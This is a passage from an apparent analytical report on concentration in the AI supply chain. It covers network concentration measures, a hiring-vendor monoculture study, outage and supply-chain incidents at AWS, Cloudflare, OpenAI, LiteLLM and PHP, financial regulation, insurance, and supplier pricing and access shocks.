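Cen and colleagues measured concentration in three ways, using only established ties between companies. The *Gini coefficient* is 0 if every company has the same number of links and approaches 1 if one company has them all. The top tenth's share is the proportion of links held by the best-connected 10% of companies. The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI) is the sum of the companies' squared shares. If four firms have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the HHI is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The inverse, 1/0.30, is about 3.3, so the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal firms.

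| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Top tenth's share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 73% | 0.012 | 83 |
| Supply of any kind | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79% | 0.025 | 40 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 0.026 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 0.036 | 28 |

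Chips and computing are the most concentrated on all three measures, with models second. The top tenth of the whole network is about 370 companies, so an 80% share doesn't mean that a handful of firms hold nearly everything.

The way the search worked explains some of this concentration, but not all of it. If the 36 developers all had the same number of links, and every link went to an outside company with no other links, the developers would hold half of the total and the network would be about as concentrated as one with 144 equal firms. If they had equal numbers of links but only with each other, the figure would be 36. The actual figure for models is 28, so a few of the developers must have far more links than the rest. Those few may also get more attention from journalists.

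The comparison between layers has a similar weakness. The starting list included Nvidia but not its rivals AMD and Intel, which probably makes the chip layer look somewhat more concentrated around Nvidia than it would in a complete map.

### Whether concentration is rising

The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share both fell during 2023 and then rose, and their overall trend through June 2026 was upward. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is increasing, and cite a rise in a third measure, the equivalent number of equal firms. By their definition, however, a rise in that number means that links are spread over more firms.

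The measures can disagree because the network is growing. If ten companies have ten links each, the Gini coefficient is 0, the top tenth has 10% of the links, and the equivalent number of equal firms is 10. If 90 small companies with one link each then join, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.43 and the top tenth's share to 53%, although none of the original ten has gained a link. The equivalent number of equal firms also rises, from 10 to 33.

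The trend since 2023 could therefore mean that the largest firms are pulling ahead, or that many small companies have joined the network with a link or two each. Either could increase *common exposure* if the newcomers all buy from the same few suppliers. Telling the two apart would require tracking the leading firms' own shares over time.

### Firms that connect separate groups

If the AI industry consisted of separate camps, each with its own chips, cloud and models, a failure in one might not reach the others. Cen and colleagues looked for such camps with the Louvain method, which sorts organisations into groups with many links within them and few between them. They found one group around OpenAI and Microsoft, another around Anthropic and Amazon, and another that includes the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei.

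These groups are not well separated. About 55% of links run between groups. The network's *modularity* is 0.416, on a scale where 0 means that the groups have no more internal links than chance would produce and values near 1 mean that there are almost no links between them. The same large firms also connect the groups. Google has links to 574 organisations outside its own group, OpenAI to 496 and Microsoft to 459. In links for chips and computing, Nvidia is connected to 165 organisations outside its group, and AMD, in second place, to 48.

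A company might buy from two camps to protect itself and still depend on the same firm further upstream. But this part of the analysis also counts regulation and legal disputes as links, so some of the bridges it identifies are not supply relationships. For example, it groups the United States with DeepSeek and Huawei, presumably because the US government restricts trade with Chinese technology firms.

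### Shares of each market

Links show who deals with whom, but not how much they buy. Market shares partly show this. Gambacorta and Shreeti put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at over 90% in 2025. That share alone gives an HHI of at least 0.81, fifteen times the figure for chips and computing on the map. Cen and colleagues expected concentration to look higher if firms were weighted by revenue.

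Gambacorta and Shreeti put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at nearly three-quarters of the cloud computing market. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts their share of business spending lower, at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. Amazon's share shrank over that period while Microsoft's and Google's grew. By the last quarter of 2025 the three had 28%, 21% and 14%, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Those shares make the market at least as concentrated as one split equally among seven firms. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives the three a combined 67%, but it may cover a different set of services, so the rise from 63% may not be real.

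Customers have more choice of models than of chips. Gambacorta and Shreeti count over 300 general-purpose models, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta dominated the market in 2025. Among finished products, ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024. Concentration is greatest at the chip layer, where an ordinary company has no say.

### Banks and their suppliers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise Britain's financial firms, regularly survey them about AI. In the 2024 survey, summarised by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), the three most common cloud providers made up 73% of all the cloud providers that firms named. The equivalent figure was 44% for model providers and 33% for data providers.

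The figure for models is evidence against strong dependence on any single developer, since the top three suppliers had less than half of the reported relationships. But it describes the industry as a whole, not individual banks. The top three would have 30% of the relationships if ten banks each used a different supplier, and also if every bank used all ten. A supplier's failure would leave one bank without a model in the first case, while every bank would still have nine alternatives in the second. Neither the number of relationships nor the number of suppliers shows how quickly a bank could switch models, which depends on whether it has already tested the alternative.

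Having several model suppliers also helps less if those suppliers share a cloud. Gambacorta and Shreeti wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively. Newer records collected by Cen and colleagues show OpenAI also serving its models through Google Cloud. Google has been an investor in Anthropic and its partner in supply deals for most of the past four years. A bank that rents one model from OpenAI and another from Anthropic could therefore be using Google's data centres for both without knowing it.

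A developer that runs on several clouds may be safer, because it can move traffic when one of them fails. Public records show which clouds a developer uses, but not how much of its work runs on each or how much spare capacity the others keep. A shared cloud raises the risk of a mass failure more when it causes a larger proportion of the suppliers' failures, and nobody outside the companies knows that proportion.

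Developers can share data suppliers too. In 2025, news reports named Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta as customers of Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data. If its staff mislabelled something, models from all four competing developers could have learned the same mistake.

The regulators repeated their survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. In 2024 outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, but that figure includes minor uses, so comparing the two doesn't show whether reliance on suppliers rose. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*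 (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. About 100 firms completed the survey, and they reported on themselves, so small differences from 2024 may mean little.

Only 24% of the firms claimed a deep understanding of their outside suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances that the systems were safe. This is the clearest field evidence so far of *reliance*, in which one firm leaves safety work to another. Banks have compliance departments and regulators to answer to, so a small retailer would probably check even less. The answers don't show that the banks would have tested more if the suppliers had promised less, or that the assurances were wrong.

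### One hiring vendor and four million applications

The effects of a shared supplier are hard to study because researchers rarely see what it does for different customers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

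Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, trust and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the job from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then scored applicants and recommended 58% of them on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat applicants who weren't recommended as rejected, since a position attracted about 2,400 applications and recruiters could hardly read them all. The researchers didn't see the employers' final decisions.

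Among the more than 35,000 people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. Among the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% (about 21 people) got none. The second group is so small because 84% of applicants applied only once.

To judge whether such rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues worked out how often people would fail everywhere if each decision were independent. If position *j* recommends a share *s*ⱼ of its applicants, the chance of failing at all *k* positions is

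(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₖ).

As a rough check, if every position independently rejected 42% of applicants, 0.42⁴, or about 3%, of those who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four. The observed 10% is about three times as high. The study's own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate was above that baseline for every number of applications.

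Some of the overlap arose because employers shared models. At least 42 models served positions at more than one employer, so a person who applied to two employers that used the same model got the same score twice. But few applicants did that, so most of the overlap must have come from different models that drew on the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

### What the independence baseline can't show

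Applicants differ in strength, so even separate recruiters would tend to reject the same weak ones. If half of the applicants each faced a 22% chance of rejection at any position and the other half 62%, the average would still be 42%, but 7.5% of all applicants would be rejected from all four positions even if each decision were made independently. Differences between applicants could therefore account for much of the gap between 3% and 10%. Jo and colleagues raised the same problem about exam questions, where models can fail together because some questions are hard.

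Bommasani and colleagues compare the pymetrics results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, 58.2% of the invented applicants who applied to two jobs heard back from neither, close to the 57.7% predicted by the independence formula. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap at pymetrics may be a feature of centralised screening.

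The comparison is inconclusive because the experimenters had made their invented applicants about equally appealing to employers. Without strong or weak candidates, the same people were less likely to be rejected repeatedly. A fairer test would follow real applicants through employers that use different vendors. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were.

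To estimate what would have happened if people had applied more widely, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939. Every one of them got recommendations from at least 52 models. In a more realistic version, people applied only to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. They then needed 25 applications to push the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. A shared vendor may not have shut anyone out completely, but an extra application helped less than applicants probably assumed.

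### A flaw that the vendor's average hid

The same records show how a customer can go wrong by trusting a supplier's test. US regulators look more closely at a hiring process if one racial group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics passed this test, with its models recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

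When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 82 of them, or 10.6% of those with enough data, failed the test for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those 82 positions. The company had tried to remove such bias from every model, and its own researchers had published reassuring overall figures, but an employer could not have used those figures to judge its own vacancy. A failed test is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

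### Whether more people end up without a job

Responding to earlier theoretical work, Hedden and Raghavan argued that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however employers screen applicants. The point also applies to the pymetrics data. If a vendor's models turn one person away from ten jobs, other applicants move up the lists for those jobs. In their view, passing a screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, especially if that person never learns they passed.

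This is a good answer to the claim that a shared vendor creates unemployment. The pymetrics study can't support that claim because it counted missing recommendations rather than lost jobs. But the answer assumes that employers fill their vacancies. Hedden and Raghavan mention in passing that firms with the same ranking might all pursue the same candidates, and that some searches might then fail.

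It also leaves open who ends up without a job. If every employer used the same algorithm and it had an extreme bias against one group, none would hire that group's members, whereas with many algorithms some employer might. Hedden and Raghavan reply that under other assumptions separate algorithms are more likely to exclude a group. They add that a shared system makes discrimination easier to find and correct. The pymetrics study supports the claim that it is easier to find. Researchers found 82 problematic positions in one company's records, which would have been hard to do across 156 employers with separate systems.

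Exclusion could also affect the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan think this unlikely, since any decent algorithm will respond to a new qualification or a better work record. But the pymetrics models scored how people played games, and an applicant who had done badly couldn't replace the result for almost a year, which is a long time for someone out of work. The strength of their argument therefore depends on what the vendor measures and how often.

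For Hedden and Raghavan, the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm is that it may stop employers from learning. They simulated 1,000 successive decisions between two options, with each decision-maker picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, people stopped choosing it and its record never recovered. When the decision-makers were split into groups with separate records, some groups were likely to keep trying the better option, and society identified it more often. Similarly, an employer never finds out how the applicants it screened out would have done. If a vendor trains its models on clients' current employees, as pymetrics did, the next model may screen out the same kinds of people.

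### When a supplier's trouble becomes its customers'

The hiring data concern common exposure, because one vendor's models affect every employer directly. A *cascade* is harder to detect, because when a supplier and its customer both do badly in the same year, one may have harmed the other or a recession may have hit both.

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, avoided this problem by studying natural disasters. A hurricane that floods a supplier's factory has nothing to do with how well a distant customer runs its business, so if the customer's sales then fall, the lost supplies are the likely reason. Listed US companies have to disclose any customer that accounts for at least a tenth of their sales, and Barrot and Sauvagnat used these disclosures to identify who supplied whom over several decades.

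After a disaster hit one of its suppliers, a customer's sales growth fell by two to three percentage points. Customers lost roughly $2.40 in sales for each dollar the supplier lost. The customers were usually much bigger than the suppliers, so losing even a modest input could disrupt a large firm. The damage also spread to the customer's other suppliers, because a manufacturer that can't finish its product needs less of its other inputs.

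Most of the harm came from suppliers whose products were hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat identified these suppliers in three ways: whether their goods were specialised rather than standard commodities, how much they spent on research, and whether they held patents. When the input was easy to buy elsewhere, customers suffered little. This is direct evidence that *substitutability* matters, and it fits the model by Elliott and colleagues, in which production stops because a customised part is missing.

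The study covers the wider US economy and mostly physical goods, so its figures don't transfer directly to AI, but the mechanism probably does. A hosted model resembles a commodity if the customer has already tested a substitute, and a patented part if the customer has built its own product by training that model further. Companies can't stockpile a support assistant's answers the way a carmaker might keep a few weeks' worth of components. Trouble at an AI supplier should therefore affect customers faster than a flood at a parts factory would, although suppliers can often restore software far sooner than they can rebuild a factory.

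Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, used data on 809 US financial institutions from 2018 to 2025 to look for effects between firms that use AI. A bank earned higher returns when banks of similar size mentioned generative AI in their official filings. Kikuchi concludes that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled" and could suffer simultaneous failures, but the data don't support a conclusion that strong. A bank that mentions AI in a filing may not use it, banks of similar size don't necessarily do business with each other, and the study doesn't observe which banks share a vendor. Higher returns at similar banks also don't show that a failure would spread between them.

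A better test would repeat Barrot and Sauvagnat's method with outages at AI suppliers in place of hurricanes. It would need to know who each supplier's customers are, how important the product is to each, and whether they had a substitute ready. Those details are mostly in private contracts.

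## Reports of failures in shared components

Contracts between AI suppliers and their customers are mostly private, but a large failure at a supplier reveals some of these relationships because its customers' services fail too. Five failures between October 2025 and October 2026 are especially well documented. Some affected AI companies directly, and others affected the cloud services and web software they rely on.

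### Two outages at infrastructure firms

Just before midnight on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, the database service DynamoDB became unreachable in Northern Virginia, one of AWS's data-centre regions. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, the fault was in the program that updates DynamoDB's entry in DNS, the internet's address book. Several copies of this program run at once. One copy had fallen behind and overwrote the current addresses with old ones. Another then deleted the old addresses because they were out of date, which left the entry blank, and the program couldn't repair it.

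Engineers restored the addresses by hand after two hours and 37 minutes, but the outage went on for almost another twelve hours. The system that manages AWS's servers needed DynamoDB to keep track of them. When DynamoDB came back, the management system had so many servers to reconnect that attempts timed out and joined the queue again, and AWS had no procedure for this. Customers' existing machines kept running, but new ones wouldn't start. Later, a backlog of network settings made healthy machines look broken, and an automatic safeguard took them out of service until engineers switched it off.

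The outage directly affected firms that ran their software in the region. Heise's *AWS Outage* mentions the messaging app Signal, which was down for hours. The outage also affected people who had never dealt with AWS, because callers to companies that used its call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

A month later, Cloudflare had an outage. The company stands between websites and their visitors to speed up pages and filter out attacks, and it handles roughly 20% of internet traffic, according to ThaiCERT's *Cloudflare Outage Causes Global Internet Disruption* (2025). Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, blames a file that feeds one of the company's machine-learning models, which estimates whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The file normally had about 60 entries, but a database change made it list many items twice. The software that read the file crashed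 when it grew past the limit of 200 entries.

Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. At first only some versions were bad, so the network kept failing and recovering, and the engineers suspected an attack. They restored most traffic after about three hours by going back to an earlier file, and everything worked again in less than six hours. Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no error pages, but the model rated all their visitors as bots. Customers that blocked bots therefore turned real people away, while those that didn't use the ratings noticed nothing.

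### An outage at OpenAI that began elsewhere

On 23 July 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, its programming assistant Codex and the API that other companies build on all began returning errors. OpenAI later said that maintenance had gone wrong at an infrastructure provider, disrupting traffic in and out of one region. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against attacks then disrupted it again. The whole incident lasted six hours and 42 minutes.

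BTW Media counted 12 affected parts of the API. During the outage, OpenAI had not named the provider or said how many customers the errors affected. OpenAI called the provider "downstream", but for the purposes of this report it was upstream, because OpenAI needed its network. A company that had built an assistant on OpenAI's model would have had trouble identifying this supplier from its own contracts.

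### A compromised library

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects programs to many AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and access keys. PyPI, the public store for Python software, blocked both after about 40 minutes, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used to check their code. The attackers had already compromised Trivy, on 19 March according to TechInformed.

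Forty minutes was long enough to do a lot of damage, because people and automated systems typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). At a steady rate, every million daily downloads means about 28,000 in 40 minutes, although some systems would have asked for an older version. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (OECD, 2026) puts the number of affected organisations at more than 2,500, but the figure is rough because an AI system wrote the summary.

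One of the victims was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A hacking group said it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor hadn't confirmed that any data had left its systems when TechInformed reported on the breach. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. The failure had spread from a scanner to a library and then to a data supplier, and finally affected the companies that train the models.

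LiteLLM released a clean version on 30 March, but another malicious version appeared on 21 October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that the company had accidentally published a key in May. When it noticed, it removed the file but didn't cancel the key. Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. Five days later, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

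### Websites that closed before anyone broke in

Also on 21 October, the maintainers of PHP released emergency fixes for two serious flaws. PHP is a programming language, not an AI component, but it runs about 70% of websites, and AI helped make the flaws dangerous. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers had found several bugs in 2024 and left them alone because nobody could exploit them. Another team later worked out how to exploit them with help from AI.

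The maintainers announced the day before that fixes for the two PHP vulnerabilities were coming. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, reported that hundreds of sites went offline as a precaution, including government sites and services run by Nintendo. Most of the harm in those first hours came from the closures. One security firm had seen attempts to exploit the vulnerabilities but no successful ones.

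*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Later that month, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported a serious break-in by a suspected China-linked group. The expected mass break-ins still hadn't happened by 30 October, according to Whittaker. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins doesn't settle that question, because the closures and quick repairs may have helped prevent them.

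### Common exposure or cascade

| Case | Hit directly | Hit at second hand | How long | What stopped it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS database, October 2025 | Firms using the Virginia region | Their callers and users | 14.5 hours | Manual repairs, restarts and limits on traffic | Common exposure, after a chain of failures inside AWS |
| Cloudflare bot-detection file, November 2025 | Websites behind Cloudflare | Their visitors | About 3 hours, with full recovery in under 6 | Return to an earlier file | Common exposure |
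| Network provider to OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI | Companies using its API | 6.7 hours | Recovery of the provider's network | Cascade, then common exposure |
| LiteLLM library, March 2026 | Firms that installed the bad versions | Mercor's customers | 40 minutes on sale, weeks of consequences | PyPI's block | Cascade and common exposure |
| PHP, October 2026 | Sites running PHP | Users of the sites that closed | Days, with many servers still unrepaired | Fixes, for those who installed them | Common exposure |

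All five cases involve *common exposure*, but only two include a documented *cascade* between firms. In those two, an intermediate firm could have protected the firms that depended on it. OpenAI could have done so if it had been able to reroute its traffic, and LiteLLM if it had not run the compromised scanner. Cloudflare's customers, by contrast, could not have protected one another by staying online.

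Common exposure was almost bound to appear more often than cascades in these reports, since they all cover failures in widely shared components. Cascades are also harder to see. AWS can time the failures of its own services to the minute, but it can't tell which of its customers' customers missed a delivery. LiteLLM's compromise affected thousands of companies, but much of the press coverage focused on one of them, a $10 billion startup with famous clients.

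### Failures that stay small

Suppose a backup supplier contains nine outages out of ten. Only the tenth will make the news, so anyone who relies on news reports will conclude that backup suppliers don't work.

Operators' publishing rules add to this bias. AWS promises a public summary only when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact". Model developers' status pages record many smaller failures that few people remember. For example, OpenAI had 30 minutes of API errors on 4 March 2026 and two disruptions of less than an hour each on 25 July, two days after the long one. Anthropic posted *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) on 29 September, and most services recovered within an hour.

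LiteLLM publishes unusually detailed accounts of its minor faults. In January 2026 a mistake in its list of model prices lasted 20 minutes but blocked no requests, because the software fell back on a copy stored with the program. In September a memory fault repeatedly took down one customer's systems. A fault in July caused no errors, but it stopped a cost-saving feature from working properly, and teams' daily spending doubled or tripled before the company fixed it six days later. A status page would not have shown the July fault, so the public record also misses some failures that do real harm.

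The rarest reports are those from firms that a failure did not affect at all. In May 2026 attackers compromised a package from the French model developer Mistral. LiteLLM announced that it was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral's models directly and never installs the package. Most unaffected firms would have had no reason to announce anything.

### A second supplier

A second supplier helps only if its service doesn't depend on whatever failed. During the AWS outage, customers that kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. But some customers of Redshift, another AWS database service, couldn't run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because Redshift checked their identities with a service in Northern Virginia.

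Firms can also become dependent on the tools they use to avoid relying on a single supplier. For example, a company might install LiteLLM because it makes it easier to use models from several developers, but the company then relies on LiteLLM.

Switching between services can fail for technical reasons even when both are working. In February 2026, LiteLLM users found that they couldn't always move a conversation between accounts on the same OpenAI service, because OpenAI had encrypted parts of the conversation and only the organisation that created those parts could reuse them. New conversations worked, so a firm that tested its backup with a single question would have missed the problem.

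After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) carried advice to use more than one supplier and to keep checking for hidden dependence on one. That is sensible, but none of the five cases includes a count of firms that switched successfully. Such a count would also have to allow for time. A company that needs an hour to switch gains nothing in a 30-minute outage and more than 13 hours in one like AWS's. (A backup is also useful when a supplier cuts off access on purpose.)

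### Fixed versions and staged updates

The best evidence for any of these protections comes from the March attack on LiteLLM. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* reproduces the company's statement that customers who ran its official packaged version were safe, because that package specifies exactly which version of each component to use. The attack came through LiteLLM's own scanner, whose version the company hadn't fixed. In response, LiteLLM announced, among other things, that it would wait before installing new versions of other people's software. If its users had waited one day, they would have avoided both the March and October releases, which were available for 40 minutes and two hours respectively.

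Waiting to update protects a firm from new faults, but it is dangerous when the new version repairs a flaw that attackers already know about. Greig quotes a researcher who estimates that about half of PHP websites run versions too old to receive the fixes. A firm therefore needs one rule for ordinary updates and a faster one for urgent repairs.

Fixed versions of hosted AI models give weaker protection. Customers who choose a dated version avoid surprise changes in the model's answers, but the model still runs on the supplier's computers, so a fixed version wouldn't have helped them during OpenAI's July outage.

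Signatures also cannot guarantee that a release is safe. After March, LiteLLM planned to let users verify that a release came from the company. In October, its own system built, signed and published the malicious version, so the signature was genuine.

Suppliers can also release an update in stages and stop if the first customers have trouble. Cloudflare was changing its database gradually, but it sent the resulting file to its whole network within minutes, because people who run bots change their tactics quickly. Good and bad files alternated during the gradual change, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Cloudflare now plans to check its own files as strictly as files from customers, and to add more switches that turn off a faulty feature everywhere at once.

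PHP's maintainers gave the largest web hosts the fixes before the public release. Whittaker thinks this probably prevented many break-ins, but the flaws were also hard to exploit, so early access may only partly explain why more break-ins didn't happen. Under this arrangement, small firms get the fixes last. LiteLLM has adopted a similar policy and will send its most urgent fixes through a private channel before it publishes them.

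Whittaker also describes PHP as badly underfunded, given how many large companies use it without paying. Each company benefits from better security in PHP whether or not it contributes.

### Knowing what is installed

A component inventory is a list of the software and services in a product, ideally including the parts inside other firms' parts. It shortens the search for affected parts after a failure, though it doesn't prevent one. The researcher Greig quotes estimates that the PHP repair would take an afternoon for an organisation that knows where all its PHP is running. The main danger was in forgotten servers, such as one hosting an old marketing site that nobody monitors.

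LiteLLM could rule out the Mistral attack because it knew what it had installed. But an inventory can't include components that suppliers don't disclose. A subscriber to Fin, for example, can list Apex but not the open-weight model inside it. None of these sources measures how much time an inventory saved or how much damage it prevented.

### Rules for suppliers to banks

Financial regulators have done more than most to deal with shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology service contracts and to plan how they would leave any supplier that supports an important function. European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical if many financial firms depend on it and would find it hard to replace. They can then inspect the supplier, recommend changes, and fine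 it if it won't cooperate.

DORA treats a hosted AI model like any other technology service, so a bank that rents one has to put it in the register, and supervisors could designate the developer. Their first list of designated suppliers, published on the day of the Cloudflare outage, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare. Under that list, a bank that rents Anthropic's model through AWS has a designated supplier, but a bank that rents the same model directly from Anthropic does not.

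Open-source libraries fit the scheme poorly. A bank can install PHP without signing a contract, so it has no supplier to list in the register. It has to manage the risk as part of its own systems.

In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the financial regulators can then set standards for them and require tests and incident reports. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026.

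The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that if many banks use the same few models to deal with customers, an outage could stop them all from providing services such as urgent payments, especially if they can't switch quickly. Many firms in the Bank's 2026 survey would struggle to judge this risk for themselves, because they rely mainly on suppliers' assurances.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed dependence on a few AI suppliers among its main concerns in November 2024. In October 2025, it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data. The board has not estimated the probability of a serious failure. The DORA registers could eventually help, because supervisors can combine them to see which banks share a supplier.

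### Insuring against simultaneous losses

An insurer can cover 10,000 shops against fire because they won't all burn down on the same night. If the shops share a cloud region, one outage can cost every shop a day's sales, and the insurer needs far more money in reserve to pay the claims at once.

Insurers limit what they pay when a client's supplier fails. Policies often set a lower maximum for such losses and exclude failures of the power grid or the internet's main networks. They commonly start paying only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours. With an eight-hour wait, the Cloudflare and OpenAI outages would have ended before cover for lost business began, and only the last six and a half hours of the AWS outage would have qualified. Customers therefore bear the losses from short outages, which are the most frequent.

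An AI model can also give the customers of thousands of firms the same bad advice without going offline. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. With such an exclusion, a shop's policy could cover a costly mistake by its staff but not the same mistake by its AI assistant.

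## Reports of price, access and product shocks

A supplier can disrupt its customers' business without an outage. It can change its price, which its customers may pass on to theirs, grant or withdraw access, or release a new capability that every firm renting the model can sell at once. Cases from 2025 and 2026 show how quickly such moves affect other firms. In most of these cases, what happened is clearer than why, and the explanation comes from an investor, a journalist or one of the companies involved.

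### Costs passed on to customers

Developers usually pay for a hosted model by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers a flat price per token, with no subscription fees or volume discounts. A new list price therefore affects every firm on those terms at the same time.

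The share of a cost change that ends up in a product's price is called *pass-through*, and it depends on who else gets the same change. In a standard textbook model of competition, *n* similar sellers pass on *n*/(*n* + 1) of a cost change that affects all of them, but only 1/(*n* + 1) of one that affects a single seller. Suppose four firms sell support assistants, and answering a query becomes 10 cents cheaper. If all four get the saving because they rent the same model, the price of an answer falls by 8 cents. If only one gets it, the price falls by 2 cents and that firm keeps the other 8.

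Cursor, a programming assistant, changed its $20 monthly plan on 16 June 2025. The old plan allowed 500 requests a month, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. The new plan included $20 worth of use at the model suppliers' list prices, plus unlimited use if subscribers let Cursor choose the model. Cursor's *Clarifying Our Pricing* (2025) estimated that $20 would buy about 225 typical requests to Sonnet 4, only a tenth fewer than the 250 allowed before. But the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones, and some subscribers got bills they hadn't expected. On 4 July Cursor apologised and offered refunds.

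In *The $20 AI trap Cursor didn't warn you about*, Gülen (2025) describes the change as shifting the cost of advanced models directly to users. Cursor explained that newer models use more tokens on long tasks, and didn't mention any supplier raising its prices. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suggested that investors' subsidies for tokens might be ending. All three explanations could be true, but none shows when Cursor's costs rose, so it's unclear how long the company absorbed the increase before its customers had to pay.

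Other firms also changed their terms that summer. Sawers (2025), in *Cursor's new pricing structure explained*, mentions that Replit began to charge for its coding agent by task difficulty and that Anthropic set stricter weekly limits for its own subscribers. If these firms' customers had all started giving models longer tasks, the firms would have had the same reason to change their terms at the same time. That would be *common exposure*, although some firms may also have found it easier to raise prices once a rival had done so.

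### Access withdrawn

In early June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, another programming assistant, less than a week's notice that it was ending nearly all direct supply of its Claude 3.x models. Windsurf described its response in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), written before Cognition bought Windsurf. Free users immediately lost the models unless they had their own access key from Anthropic. Windsurf found some capacity at other companies that host Claude, but not enough, so it cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch.

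Windsurf thus had a substitute ready on the first day, but its users could also switch to competing products. The American Bazaar reported that Cursor and other competitors received direct access to Claude 4 at its release, while Windsurf did not. Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 by 16 July, about six weeks after the cut.

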